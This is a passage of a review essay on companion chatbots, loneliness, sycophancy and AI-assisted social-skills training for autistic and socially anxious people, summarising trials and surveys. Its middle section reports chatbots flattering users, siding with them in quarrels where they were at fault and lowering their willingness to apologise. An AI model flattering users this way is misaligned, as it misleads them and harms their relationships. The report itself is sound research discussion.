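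The survey also found that about 93% of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship. Of every hundred, 33 used AI as a companion. Even if all 7 who lacked a strong in-person friendship were among those 33, the other 26 had one. For most of these users, the companion had not replaced every friend, though it may have taken up time they would otherwise have spent with friends.

### Three weeks with Replika

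Random assignment avoids comparing people who chose to use a companion chatbot with people who didn't. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 American adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day. In the chatbot group, 78 people completed the 21 days, as did 77 in the word-game group. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a questionnaire about friendships, support and belonging) or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

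The trial therefore supports neither hypothesis. But with fewer than 80 people per group, it would probably have missed any effect much smaller than 0.45 standard deviations, and it did not count how often participants saw other people.

The chatbot group did report a stronger wish to connect on days 7 and 14. On day 7 it averaged 1.95 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.46 in the word-game group. The difference had disappeared by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret the stronger wish as a desire to connect with other people, which would fit the practice hypothesis. But the questions were about wanting someone to talk to, support or company "right now", and did not specify a human. Chatting with Replika may have made people want friends or left them unsatisfied.

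People who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had helped their relationships (a correlation of 0.71 on day 21), but they did not score higher on the social health questionnaire. Perhaps the benefit was too small for the questionnaire to detect, or people who liked the chatbot gave it too much credit.

The participants were also not typical companion users. The researchers paid them to take part, and their wish for company was weak. Four weeks later, 65 people from each group answered a survey. In the Replika group, 14 had kept using it, while in the games group, 40 had kept playing. This is some evidence against the fear that anyone who tries a companion gets hooked, but it is weak evidence about people like López, who sought one out.

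### A month with ChatGPT

Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran a larger study in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. They also assigned people to have open-ended conversations, to discuss personal topics ("Help me reflect on what I am most grateful for") or to discuss impersonal ones, such as the history of technology.

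Everyone in the study had a chatbot, so it can't show how having one compares with having none. Both loneliness and contact with people fell very slightly over the month, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain this.

The study can compare different kinds of chatbot use. The table shows regression coefficients adjusted for participants' starting scores. The first two columns cover conditions the researchers assigned, and the last covers how long people chose to talk.

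| Outcome | Expressive voice instead of text | Personal instead of open topics | Longer daily use (chosen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Contact with people | +0.03 (p = 0.09) | none reported | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

The condition people were assigned to changed their loneliness by at most a few hundredths of a point on a scale from 1 to 4. Personal conversations, the condition most like talking to a companion, made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but less dependent on the chatbot.

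Even these comparisons are not purely randomised, because the analysis adjusts for how long people talked, which the assigned condition affected. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice. Text users and voice users who talked equally long may therefore differ in other ways.

The study's most worrying result, in the last column, is that people who used ChatGPT longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the study did not assign them to heavy use, so something else may explain the result. For example, a participant whose partner moved out in the second week might talk to ChatGPT for longer and finish the month lonelier and with less company. Adjusting for loneliness in the first week would not account for that. Heavy use could still be harmful, but testing this would require a trial that assigns people to different amounts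 of use.

ChatGPT also encouraged contact with other people, which a companion built to hold attention might not do. By a language model's count, 23% of its text messages to the average user mentioned the value of human connection, and 15% suggested a social activity. This may have limited any substitution of the chatbot for people.

### A supportive chatbot against a stranger

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, reports a one-week study in which people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot. Loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, but the chatbot users were significantly less lonely than the control group on four of the seven days, so the chatbot probably gave some relief. A measurement taken straight after a chat can't show whether the relief lasts or what people do with it.

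The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a longer trial with 296 students in their first semester. Every day for two weeks, they texted a randomly paired fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. According to Li, in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, the researchers had designed the chatbot, Sam, to give consistent support, so a lack of warmth probably doesn't explain why it failed to reduce loneliness.

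The result also matters for rehearsal. Texting already removes the need to answer at once or control one's facial expressions, so a shy student can practise with another student as easily as with Sam, and the other student may also become a friend.

### A year on Character.AI

The trials lasted a month at most, but people often use companion chatbots for much longer. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of those, 331 still used chatbots and 108 had stopped.

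People who used the app more intensively at the start were more likely to be using it a year later, and more likely to use it for companionship. One would not expect this if people practised on the app until they no longer needed it. But some of the 108 who left may have outgrown it, and it would have been useful to know whether they left for friends or out of boredom.

At the second survey, heavier social users tended to spend less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people tended to have lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues see this as support for substitution. However, they measured time with people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether the app reduced it or whether people with little company turned to the app. The link is also weak, with coefficients of about −0.17 from intensity of use to time with people and 0.14 from time with people to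 well-being. Their product is about −0.02, so a user one standard deviation above average in intensity would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower through the link with time spent with people.

People who used the app most at the start were less likely to answer the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this as well as they could, but if the people the app affected most were also the least likely to answer, the true link could be stronger than the one reported.

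### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can also test substitution by taking the chatbot away. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks (306 people) or one day (319 people). A browser extension blocked the services.

Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations, p = 0.03) and reported more frequent in-person contact (by 0.18, p = 0.02). Time spent socialising did not differ significantly between the groups on average, but the gap widened over the two weeks.

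This is the best experimental evidence that AI can displace human contact, although it is not about companion chatbots. About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. When they couldn't use it, some asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues. Using ChatGPT for productivity had apparently been replacing small occasions to talk to somebody.

The effects are small, and the participants reported them while knowing that they had given up AI. Anyone who expected to become more sociable may have noticed each conversation more. Participants also dropped out at different rates, 14% in the two-week group and 26% in the other. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness had grown to 0.16, although ChatGPT's records showed no significant difference in use between the groups. Perhaps people had revived friendships that continued without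 further effort. Something other than AI use, such as pride in having managed without it, may also have influenced their answers.

### Flattery and the unmade apology

Even if a companion takes no time from users' relationships, it can affect them by changing how users judge the people in their lives. Researchers call a chatbot's excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the user in 51% of quarrels where readers of an online forum had judged the user to be in the wrong.

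The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum's readers. In the third, participants chatted for eight turns with a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot about a real quarrel of their own. The table shows how the flattered group's ratings differed from the other group's.

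| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel (804 people) | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel (801 people) | +43% | −21% |
| Own quarrel (800 people) | +25% | −10% |

Repair meant steps such as apologising or changing one's own behaviour. The effect was smallest for real quarrels, at about half a point on a seven-point scale, but it came from one short chat. It did not change with whether the reply sounded friendly or machine-like, or whether people were told it came from a human or an AI. A label saying "you are talking to an AI" would therefore probably not help.

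In the first two experiments, the comparison group received replies that challenged them, so part of the gap may be a benefit of honesty rather than a harm of flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. In one of its experiments, with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Both results can be right, because blame and willingness to apologise are different things. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions, and nobody checked whether the participants apologised.

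Flattery can undermine rehearsal. Suppose a user who forgot a friend's birthday dinner tells a companion about it, perhaps meaning to practise an apology. The companion replies, "You had so much on. A real friend would understand." The user now sees nothing to apologise for and never practises. Even if the user does try out an apology, a companion that forgives at once is poor preparation for a friend who is still hurt. The preprint of the same paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also reports that flattering replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. An agent meant for rehearsal should bring up that point of view, for example by asking how the friend felt about the missed dinner.

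Cheng and colleagues chose quarrels in which the participant was arguably at fault. But a socially anxious person who apologises for everything may be better off hearing that they did nothing wrong.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested flattery in a three-week study of 1,364 people. Some discussed personal dilemmas with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot in 12 sessions, and the rest had no chatbot. The flattered group rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent just as much time with people, so if the effect is real, counting conversations would miss this harm.

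Users are unlikely to avoid flattering chatbots on their own. When 500 people tried all three styles without knowing which was which, 55% wanted to continue with the flattering one, often because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. This preference gives companies a commercial reason to keep the flattery.

### Socially anxious users

None of these trials selected people for social anxiety. Guingrich and Graziano came closest, comparing 31 psychologically vulnerable Replika users with 47 others, using measures such as loneliness, self-esteem and mental health conditions. The vulnerable users did not report larger effects on their social lives, good or bad. This is slightly reassuring, but the groups were small and social anxiety is only one kind of vulnerability.

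In the study by Fang and colleagues, people who tended to avoid their own emotions finished the month lonelier. This correlation was exploratory, and such people might have become lonelier even without ChatGPT.

In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a flattering or neutral chatbot, then thought about raising it with somebody close to them. The flattered group felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26 standard deviations) and expected to need more effort to make the other person understand (by 0.18). Both are reasons not to phone a friend for somebody who already dreads calling. The companion would then act as a safety behaviour, keeping the person from learning how the call would have gone.

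People who gave up ChatGPT made small requests of others, such as asking a colleague for an idea. A therapist might set a similar task as homework, and an anxious person who asks a chatbot instead misses the practice without noticing.

The practice hypothesis could still hold for some anxious users, particularly those who talk to almost nobody. A trial could assign such people to a companion chatbot or to a waiting list and count the conversations they start with other people each week.

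### Autistic users

In *Can I be More Social with a Chatbot?*, Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues (2024) studied companionship instead of training. Six autistic and six non-autistic adults chatted with Kuki, a chatbot with the persona of an 18-year-old woman from Leeds, for one to four weeks. They could talk about anything and averaged 13 minutes a day. The researchers analysed the chats and interviewed all the participants afterwards.

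The autistic participants were willing to talk to Kuki, but the researchers saw no sign that they formed a relationship with it. They trusted Kuki more than the non-autistic participants did and expected empathy and deeper conversation from it. The non-autistic participants kept testing what Kuki could do and were content with its basic skills.

The trust is a reason for caution, since a user who takes a chatbot seriously may also take its flattery seriously. The lack of attachment is less reassuring than it seems, because people who wanted depth may have found Kuki too shallow. Kuki runs on rules its developers wrote over some 20 years, not on a language model. A current companion could give the same six people much more of what they were looking for.

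The researchers asked participants whether Kuki had helped them learn to socialise with others, but did not observe them with other people. With 12 participants, the study is better evidence of what autistic users may want from a companion than of how a companion affects them.

Makers of social robots have had the opposite problem. Embodied, whose robot Moxie teaches social skills to autistic children, told Scientific American that children easily took the robot for a real being. The company was trying to make Moxie lifelike enough to hold a child's interest, but not so lifelike that the child treated it as human.

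López seems to have found a balance by himself. He says the characters' predictable replies interrupt his immersion when he gets too absorbed in their flirting. Catherine Lord, a clinical psychologist who specialises in autism, worries that a companion could deepen the isolation of users who have no such check and no therapist to guide them. López's account fits the practice hypothesis well, but it is one man's report, and it depends on his having told real people that he was autistic, which Paradot could not do for him. Only then could he find out that they didn't mind.

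## Autistic people's objections and the question of whose norms are taught

Many autistic adults already ask general chatbots such as ChatGPT about problems with colleagues, although these chatbots were not designed to teach social skills. In *It's the only thing I can trust* (Jang, Moharana and colleagues, 2024), 11 autistic workers put their own questions to GPT-4 and to a person. The workers were 22 to 50 years old, nine were women, and their jobs had ranged from food service to investment banking.

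Each of the 11 workers had two chats of up to ten minutes with GPT-4 and two with a graduate student. The researchers told them that both partners were chatbots so that nobody would hold back criticism. This also meant that a general liking for software couldn't explain the result. Nine workers preferred GPT-4.

| Average rating out of 7 | GPT-4 | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 5.75 | 4.20 |
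| Understanding of the user | 6.05 | 4.75 |
| Wish to use it again | 6.00 | 4.35 |
| Dependability | 5.55 | 4.40 |

GPT-4 at first wrote longer answers than the student. For the last five workers, the researchers brought the length and speed of its answers closer to the student's, and its lead in helpfulness grew.

The workers liked the numbered steps, quick replies, privacy and friendly tone. "It's awfully earnest, and I don't get that a lot," said one. Most of these qualities have little to do with whether the advice was good. Many workers had nobody better to ask. Five said they had no source of help with communication at work, and one had stopped asking her husband because his reactions hurt. The student often asked follow-up questions before answering, which seven workers found tiresome, while GPT-4 guessed at the situation and answered at once.

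A counsellor who trains autistic students for work then read the chats. She thought much of GPT-4's advice, such as keeping written records of a conflict with a supervisor, matched her own. But it told people to be "approachable" without saying what that involves. It also assumed that difficult meetings would go well, so a worker whose supervisor refused a request would not know what to do next. When a veterinary assistant asked about a confrontation, GPT-4 gave top priority to satisfying the other side. The counsellor thought this could push the veterinary assistant past her own limits.

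Some answers recommended eye contact, smiling and joining large group discussions. Others encouraged workers to embrace their unique qualities, which the counsellor also objected to because many autistic people have got into trouble at work for doing so. She was satisfied with the student's answers, but the student had consulted a practitioner, apparently the same counsellor, before the study. The paper doesn't mention concealing from her which answers came from GPT-4.

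The workers preferred the advice that the expert trusted less. Jang and colleagues treat this as a conflict over whose judgement should count, but it is also partly due to missing evidence, since nobody checked what happened when a worker followed the advice.

### The objection in four steps

The counsellor's job is to help people get by in workplaces as they are. Many autistic people object to that aim, and their argument applies to rehearsal with agents as much as to training by people:

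1. When autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, both sides contribute.
2. Training only the autistic side encourages autistic people to hide their autism.
3. Hiding it is bad for their mental health.
4. A higher score after training may therefore not be a benefit.

### Misunderstanding on both sides

The autistic sociologist Damian Milton named the double empathy problem in 2012. *The social self*, a review of communication research, quotes his definition of it as a "disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors". On this view, a non-autistic manager who takes an autistic employee's direct question as rude has misunderstood the employee, just as the employee may have failed to see how the question would sound.

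There is good evidence that non-autistic people misread autistic people. In an experiment by Cheang and colleagues, described in *Empathy and Interest Towards an Autistic Person* (Rum, Genzer and colleagues, 2025), members of the public watched people recount emotional events and judged the feelings of autistic speakers less accurately than those of non-autistic speakers.

The stronger claim is that communication works well between autistic people and breaks down only between autistic and non-autistic people. An influential study of 72 people supported this with a version of the game Telephone, in which each person retells a story to the next. Chains that alternated autistic and non-autistic people lost details faster than chains of either group alone.

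The same team did not find this in a larger replication. Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, tested 311 people in chains of six at three sites in Britain and the United States. Mixed chains did no worse than the others. The data favoured a model that ignored chain type, by about 8 to 1 for a fictional story and 125 to 1 for a factual one. All-autistic chains lost details of the fictional story slightly faster than non-autistic ones (p = 0.042), a difference of about three details out of 30 over the whole chain. The researchers had not predicted this difference, and it may be due to chance.

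The replication is still evidence against the idea that autistic people are generally poor at passing on information. It is weaker evidence that they get on better with each other. According to the paper's discussion, people preferred learning from someone of their own group, but the paper's estimates of rapport were only about two points higher in all-autistic chains than in mixed chains, on a scale from 0 to 500. Only people in non-autistic chains reported clearly more rapport than those in mixed chains.

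Foster, Ackerman and colleagues (2025) got a different result with a livelier task. In *Rapport in same and mixed neurotype groups of autistic and non-autistic adults*, 143 adults built towers in groups of four. All-autistic groups found the task friendlier and more enjoyable than mixed groups did. Autistic people felt less rapport when they worked with non-autistic people, whereas non-autistic people's ratings were similar either way. If that pattern holds, a non-autistic person may not notice that an autistic colleague feels less rapport.

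According to the review *Communication in Autistic Adults* (2025), more mutual gaze is associated with higher rapport in non-autistic pairs but lower rapport in autistic pairs. Trained eye contact may therefore suit some partners and not others, although the finding is a correlation.

The evidence supports the first step well as a description of how people misjudge each other. It is less certain that a mismatch between partners causes conversations to fail. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning autistic people to autistic or non-autistic partners, but Crompton and colleagues assigned people to chains by age, gender, order of recruitment and availability.

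### Whether training teaches people to hide

Masking, or camouflaging, means hiding autistic traits to pass as non-autistic. Researchers usually measure it with the Camouflaging Autistic Traits Questionnaire, in which people rate 25 statements about themselves. Its three parts cover "compensation", such as copying other people or preparing scripts; hiding traits; and "assimilation", which includes forcing oneself to socialise and feeling that one is performing.

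In *Camouflaging and autism*, Arnold, Bitsika and Sharpley (2026) reviewed 389 studies and found the concept of camouflaging badly muddled. They point out that "compensation" looks much like the ordinary way people learn social skills, by watching, imitating and rehearsing, and that social skills training teaches these same methods. Someone who uses the Nara trainer as intended, by watching a skilled speaker and copying them, could therefore score higher on the compensation part of the questionnaire just for doing the exercise.

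That makes the second step partly true by definition, but also less worrying. The more important question is whether training leads people to suppress things they need or to feel false, which probably depends on the skill. Someone can learn to ask about a colleague's twisted ankle without hiding anything, but learning to sit still can mean suppressing rocking, which may be how they stay calm. Noora's trial measured empathetic replies and confidence but not masking, so it can't show whether the training led users to suppress needs or feel false.

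Pressure to mask may also come from sources other than non-autistic norms. In *Camouflaging in Autistic Adults is Modulated by Autistic and Neurotypical Characteristics* (2024), autistic people reported masking more with autistic partners than with non-autistic ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The researchers suggest that people make more effort with those they most want to get on with. But the partners were imaginary, so the result may not hold in real conversations.

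### Masking and mental health

People who mask more tend to have worse mental health. Hodge and Meltzoff (2026) reviewed 48 studies in *The relationship between autistic camouflaging and mental health*. About 20 of the 24 that looked at depression found this link, as did 18 of the 21 that looked at anxiety. Most of these studies measured masking and mental health at the same time, so they can't show which came first. Anxiety may lead people to mask, and bullying may cause both.

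The link was usually strongest for assimilation and weaker for compensation, the part closest to practised skills. Three of the papers found no relation between compensation and depression. This is moderately good news for rehearsal. It also suggests that the questionnaire partly measures social anxiety, since assimilation and social anxiety both involve feeling unable to be oneself in company. In one study's statistical analysis, three items from a social anxiety scale grouped with the eight assimilation items.

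Two newer studies have designs better suited to testing whether masking causes harm, and their results disagree. *Does Camouflaging Cause Reduced Quality of Life?* (Lundin Remnélius, Neufeld and colleagues, 2024) compared 70 pairs of Swedish twins. The twin who masked more reported a lower quality of life, even among identical twins, so shared genes and upbringing can't explain the difference. But bullying or depression may have led one twin to mask more and also lowered that twin's quality of life. Only 22 of the 140 twins were autistic, and only ten of the 42 identical pairs included an autistic twin.

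van der Putten, Mol and colleagues (2025), in *Camouflaging in autism*, instead followed 332 autistic adults in the Netherlands for about two years. Those who masked more had worse mental health at the start, but theirs then improved slightly, while that of people who masked less got slightly worse. This probably doesn't mean that masking is healthy. Some of the change may again be extreme scores drifting towards the average, and the effect shrank by a third when the researchers adjusted for mental health at the start. The participants were also at least 30 years old, so masking could have done its damage long before.

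The evidence on the third step therefore consists of a well-established correlation, one twin study consistent with a causal effect, and one follow-up study that found no sign of harm over two years. This justifies the caution Hodge and Meltzoff advise about training people to blend in, but it doesn't show that learning to ask follow-up questions makes people ill.

### What the objection gets right about scores

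The fourth step doesn't depend on proof that training causes harm, because a score that counts correct replies doesn't measure whether the conversation was any better for the person being trained. Autism Answers Back makes this complaint about Noora's trial, which didn't measure whether users found conversations better, felt less lonely or were better understood by their partners. The blog acknowledges that the paper discusses double empathy at length, but says the outcome measures don't reflect it.

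The blog proposes that autistic people write some of the model answers and that users choose which style to practise. This would have helped the user whose sympathetic "Me too" Noora marked as wrong. A program could accept the reply and explain that some listeners will take it as a change of subject. The user would learn more from that than from a rejection.

### Replies to the objection

The most obvious reply is that autistic people ask for this kind of help. Nine of the 11 workers in the study by Jang and colleagues wanted to keep using GPT-4 for social advice, and nearly everyone in Noora's trial had said they wanted to socialise better. An adult who wants to practise small talk shouldn't have to wait until researchers settle the theory of double empathy.

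Autistic people also have jobs and friendships at stake now, while employers still judge people by their eye contact. An autistic adviser to the Dutch study described being open about the diagnosis for a few years and then going silent about it again. The adviser thought masking had drawbacks but was worth it on balance, and wrote that until society changes, "I will have to fix this myself."

Learning a skill doesn't oblige anyone to use it. Being able to make small talk gives a person the choice to skip it on a tiring day. But this choice depends on other people. Jang and colleagues worry that supervisors might come to expect autistic employees to run their messages through a language model. Coworkers who have seen someone chat easily may also take that person's silence as unfriendliness.

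Children have even less freedom. Noora's trial accepted 11-year-olds, and schools referred the children who practised in the Hong Kong virtual reality room. A child can agree to a session without having any real say in its purpose. A program could at least let users of any age choose which skill to practise and turn off feedback they dislike, such as advice on gaze, while keeping the advice on questions.

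These replies are good reasons to offer training to people who want it, but they don't make the score a good measure of whether the training helped them.

### Goals that autistic people choose

Surveys of autistic people's priorities partly support both sides. *Neuro-affirmative support for autism, the Double Empathy Problem and monotropism* (2025) summarises research by Dwyer and colleagues, who compared the priorities of autistic people with those of non-autistic relatives, friends and professionals. Both groups wanted support to improve wellbeing. The autistic group gave much less backing to "normalisation" as a goal, less to "adaptive skills", and somewhat more to supportive environments and changes in society.

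That seems to conflict with the Yale survey for the small-talk robot, in which most of the autistic adults wanted to get better at balanced conversation. But people may want a skill for themselves without wanting services to make it a goal for autistic people in general. The Yale question was also about people's own skills, so respondents had little room to answer that their colleagues should improve instead.

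Autistic adults object to particular goals rather than to teaching as such. In *The Social Validity of Behavioral Interventions* (2024), they endorsed many common goals, especially those concerned with safety and quality of life, but rejected others, such as reducing stimming (repetitive movements or sounds, often calming) and curbing intense interests. Clinicians in Italian focus groups, reported in *Redefining autism in adulthood interventions in and through social virtual environments* (2026), similarly described their aims as wellbeing and personal agency rather than normal-looking behaviour.

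An agent built around such goals might still teach users to ask follow-up questions, but its designers would judge it differently, perhaps by asking users whether a conversation was comfortable, how tired they felt afterwards and whether the other person had understood them. Some users might choose a goal that lowers their score on existing tests, such as leaving a party after an hour without apologising.

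### Agents that explain instead of correcting

Suppose a manager writes, "Maybe have another look at the slides when you get a minute." An agent could explain that this may be a polite order to redo them before the meeting, or a suggestion the employee is free to ignore. It could then propose a question to find out which, such as "Do you want changes before Thursday?" The employee can learn what the manager wants without having to look or sound different.

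One worker in the study by Jang and colleagues called this sort of use "neurotypical worldbuilding". The counsellor also saw a high demand for help at the moment a problem comes up, which rehearsal the evening before can't provide. But the employee still does all the adapting while the manager keeps writing vague messages. The agent is also guessing about a person it has no direct knowledge of, and GPT-4 tends to assume the details, so a confident wrong guess is likely.

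Telling an agent that one is autistic should in principle help it give more suitable advice. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested the effect in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* They wrote dilemmas based on 12 stereotypes about autistic people, had six language models produce variations, and collected 345,000 answers to questions of the form "Should I do A or B?" The compared prompts differed only in whether they mentioned autism, so differences in the answers show the effect of mentioning it.

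The largest effect was on advice about invitations. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining them 15.5% of the time when the user didn't mention autism and 74.4% when the user did. Across the six models, mentioning autism made this advice about 2.4 times as common. Most models also became more likely to advise against dates, confrontations and trying something new. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

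The study can't show how often the models should have advised staying at home. In the original version of the dilemma, the user was worn out after a long day at work, and an autistic person may have more reason than most to rest. Wohn and colleagues interviewed 11 autistic adults, who disagreed about such advice. One was glad not to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". Another said, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." A third was furious that a model had discouraged an autistic user from asking somebody out.

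For an autistic person who is also socially anxious, routine advice to stay at home supports the avoidance that exposure is meant to reduce. In Jang and colleagues' study, by contrast, GPT-4 still recommended behaviour that requires masking, though less often, after users said they were autistic. Neither kind of advice is based on what the particular user wants. Wohn and colleagues' interviewees suggested describing specific traits and aims instead of only the label, or asking the same question with and without it. For example, "I'd like to go, but noise wears me out after an hour" is a better basis for advice than "I'm autistic".

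### Training the other person

If misunderstanding runs both ways, the non-autistic partner could learn something too, and a single sentence disclosing that the other person is autistic may be enough to help. Rum and colleagues randomly assigned 99 non-autistic students to watch one of two versions of a video, under two minutes long, in which an autistic man talked about the end of a relationship. In one version, he mentioned in his introduction that he was autistic. The researchers compared the students' ratings of 12 emotions with his own.

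Students who knew he was autistic judged his emotions more accurately, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also keener to meet him (0.65) and to hear another of his stories (0.73). They were no more accurate at tracking, second by second, how positive or negative he felt. In two further experiments, with 96 science and engineering students and 76 adults who weren't students, knowing he was autistic made people more interested in working with him, though it did not make the science and engineering students keener to meet him or hear more.

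Random assignment makes this better causal evidence than any of the studies linking masking to mental health. But it covers only one man, one story and an audience that didn't have to reply. Rum and colleagues also relied partly on people's own reports of their empathy, and few people like to appear cold towards somebody who has just disclosed a diagnosis. In the retelling experiment, rapport was also higher when people knew who was autistic, by just under 20 points out of 500, but Crompton and colleagues had not assigned that knowledge at random.

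The autistic person bears the risk of disclosure. A student who sympathises with the man in the video has no say in his career, but a manager can refuse an autistic employee a promotion. Jang and colleagues considered GPT-4's advice to disclose at work highly questionable, given the evidence of discrimination.

An agent could shift some of the effort to the manager. Jang and colleagues suggest that language models could help non-autistic people adapt to how autistic people communicate, though they did not build or test such a tool. The manager might practise with a simulated employee who takes "when you get a minute" literally, and learn to write "Please change slides 4 and 6 by Thursday" instead. Autistic people would need to write or check the employee's part, or the manager might practise with one of the stereotypes that Wohn and colleagues found. Clear instructions would also help employees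 who haven't told anyone at work that they are autistic.

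## What the cases share, where they differ and which agent behaviour supports transfer

The table compares the main cases. For each, it gives the highest level at which users improved: scores inside the tool (1), staged role-play with a person (2), an arranged but natural conversation (3), daily behaviour (4) or life outcomes such as jobs (5).

| Case | Users | Skill | What the agent does | Compared with | Highest level with a gain | Maintenance | Main weakness |
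|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noora | Autistic people aged 11 to 35 | Empathetic replies | Gives a remark, marks the reply, shows a model answer | Waiting list | 3 | Not tested | Test closely resembled the practice |
| Job interview training (VR-JIT and its youth version) | Autistic adults and school leavers | Job interviews | Filmed manager grows sterner, coach marks answers | Usual services | 5, uncertain; 2 more firmly | Jobs counted for six months | Small trials, run with the developers |
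| Hong Kong virtual room | Autistic children | Social reciprocity | Characters act out set scenes, trainer guides | Waiting list | 2; no clear gain at 4 | Unknown | Trainer's share of the effect unknown |
| MACH | University students | Interview delivery | Interviews, then shows graphs of smiles and pauses | Practice without graphs; video tips | 2 | Not tested | Gain only among women |
| LISSA | Autistic teenagers | Conversation delivery | Chats while icons flash red | Nothing | None, opinions only | Not tested | One session |
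| Nara trainer | Autistic children; healthy adults | Storytelling, requests | Compares the user with skilled speakers | Nothing, or a group that chose not to train | 2 | Three people at three months | No randomised test with people |
| Jibo | Autistic adults | Small talk | Chats, gives fewer hints over time | Nothing | 1; 4 in interviews | Not tested | Robot was the only partner measured |
| NAO with a therapist | Autistic children | Social communication | Joins in a therapist's sessions | Therapist alone; usual care | Unclear | Unknown | Excitement about the robot may explain the gain |
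| Virtual exposure | Adults with social anxiety disorder | Facing feared conversations | Therapist steers friendly or hostile characters | Real-life exposure; waiting list | 4 by patients' reports; 2 in speeches | Three to twelve months | Trials disagree about real people |
| Rehearsal | Online workers | Handling conflict | Stays angry, offers other replies | Lecture | 2 | Not tested | Comparison group did not practise |
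| Counsellor training | Novice counsellors | Empathy, questions | Plays a client, comments on each message | Practice without comments | 1 | Not tested | Software scored the results |
| Replika | Adults in general | None | Chats about anything | Word games | None | No gain to maintain | Few lonely or anxious users |

Maintenance is the weakest column. Apart from virtual exposure, hardly any of these cases has evidence that a social skill lasted.

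The level column partly reflects what researchers tested. For example, nobody tested LISSA's teenagers with a human partner, whereas the Hong Kong researchers looked for a benefit in daily life.

Among the programs for autistic users, Noora and the interview trainer showed the most transfer. Both give users repeated practice in one kind of exchange and feedback on every answer. These features may matter, but the comparison can't establish that they do, because the users were also older than the Hong Kong children and practised different skills. To find out, researchers have to change one feature and keep the rest the same.

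### Better in the headset than in the classroom

The clearest failure of transfer appears in *Improving Children’s Social Skills With Virtual Reality* (Alsem, van Dijk and de Castro, 2026), which studied a single virtual reality session with 49 children aged 7 to 13 at two Dutch special schools. Just over half were autistic. Teachers chose one skill for each child: staying calm when angry (26 children), asking to join a group (12) or saying no (11).

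The children learned a short phrase, such as "Can I join you?", and practised for 20 minutes with virtual pupils controlled by an experimenter. Those working on anger lost a can-knocking game to a pupil who bragged about winning.

In a new scene immediately after the training, the children did much better than before it (partial eta squared = 0.35, where 0.14 counts as large; p < 0.001). Two weeks later, teachers' ratings of the same skill in class had not changed significantly (partial eta squared = 0.07, p = 0.071), and their ratings of aggression and emotional problems had not either.

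A small classroom gain is still possible. An effect of 0.07 counts as medium by the same convention, and teachers answered only two questions per skill. However, the teachers had chosen the skills and knew about the training, which should have made them more likely to see improvement.

The gain measured in the headset may also overstate what the children learned. They had just heard which phrase to use, the same experimenter played the other pupils, and without a control group it is unclear how much scores improve just from trying a second time.

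Alsem and colleagues suggest that one session was too little. They also point out that nothing, such as a weekly goal or a reminder from the teacher, linked it to the classroom. The scenes did not come from each child's own life, and the children rated their emotional involvement at only 2.2 out of 5, although they gave the training 8.8 out of 10. Low involvement is an especially plausible explanation when the skill is controlling anger, because a child who stays calm without being very angry has had little practice at calming down.

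The study can't separate these explanations. A planned trial, *One-Session Versus Three-Sessions of Virtual Reality Exposure Therapy for Public Speaking Anxiety*, should help test the first explanation, though it addresses a different problem.

When autistic children don't transfer a skill, a general inability to do so is unlikely to be the reason. Carruthers, Pickles and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond intervention into daily life*, found nine randomised trials in which young autistic children had learned a social communication skill and researchers had measured transfer. Eight of the trials showed at least some transfer. That is a weak standard, but the result suggests that the training and its setting matter.

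### Eight design choices

| Design choice | Evidence that it supports transfer |
|---|---|
| Specific feedback | Tested directly, with gains in interviews with a person |
| A partner who can be bored or displeased | Tested directly for one session, where a supportive audience worked better |
| Tasks with real people | Partly tested in human-led training, with mixed results |
| Rising difficulty | Present in the interview trainer |
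| A narrow target | Present in Noora and the interview trainer |
| Varied examples | Present in Noora |
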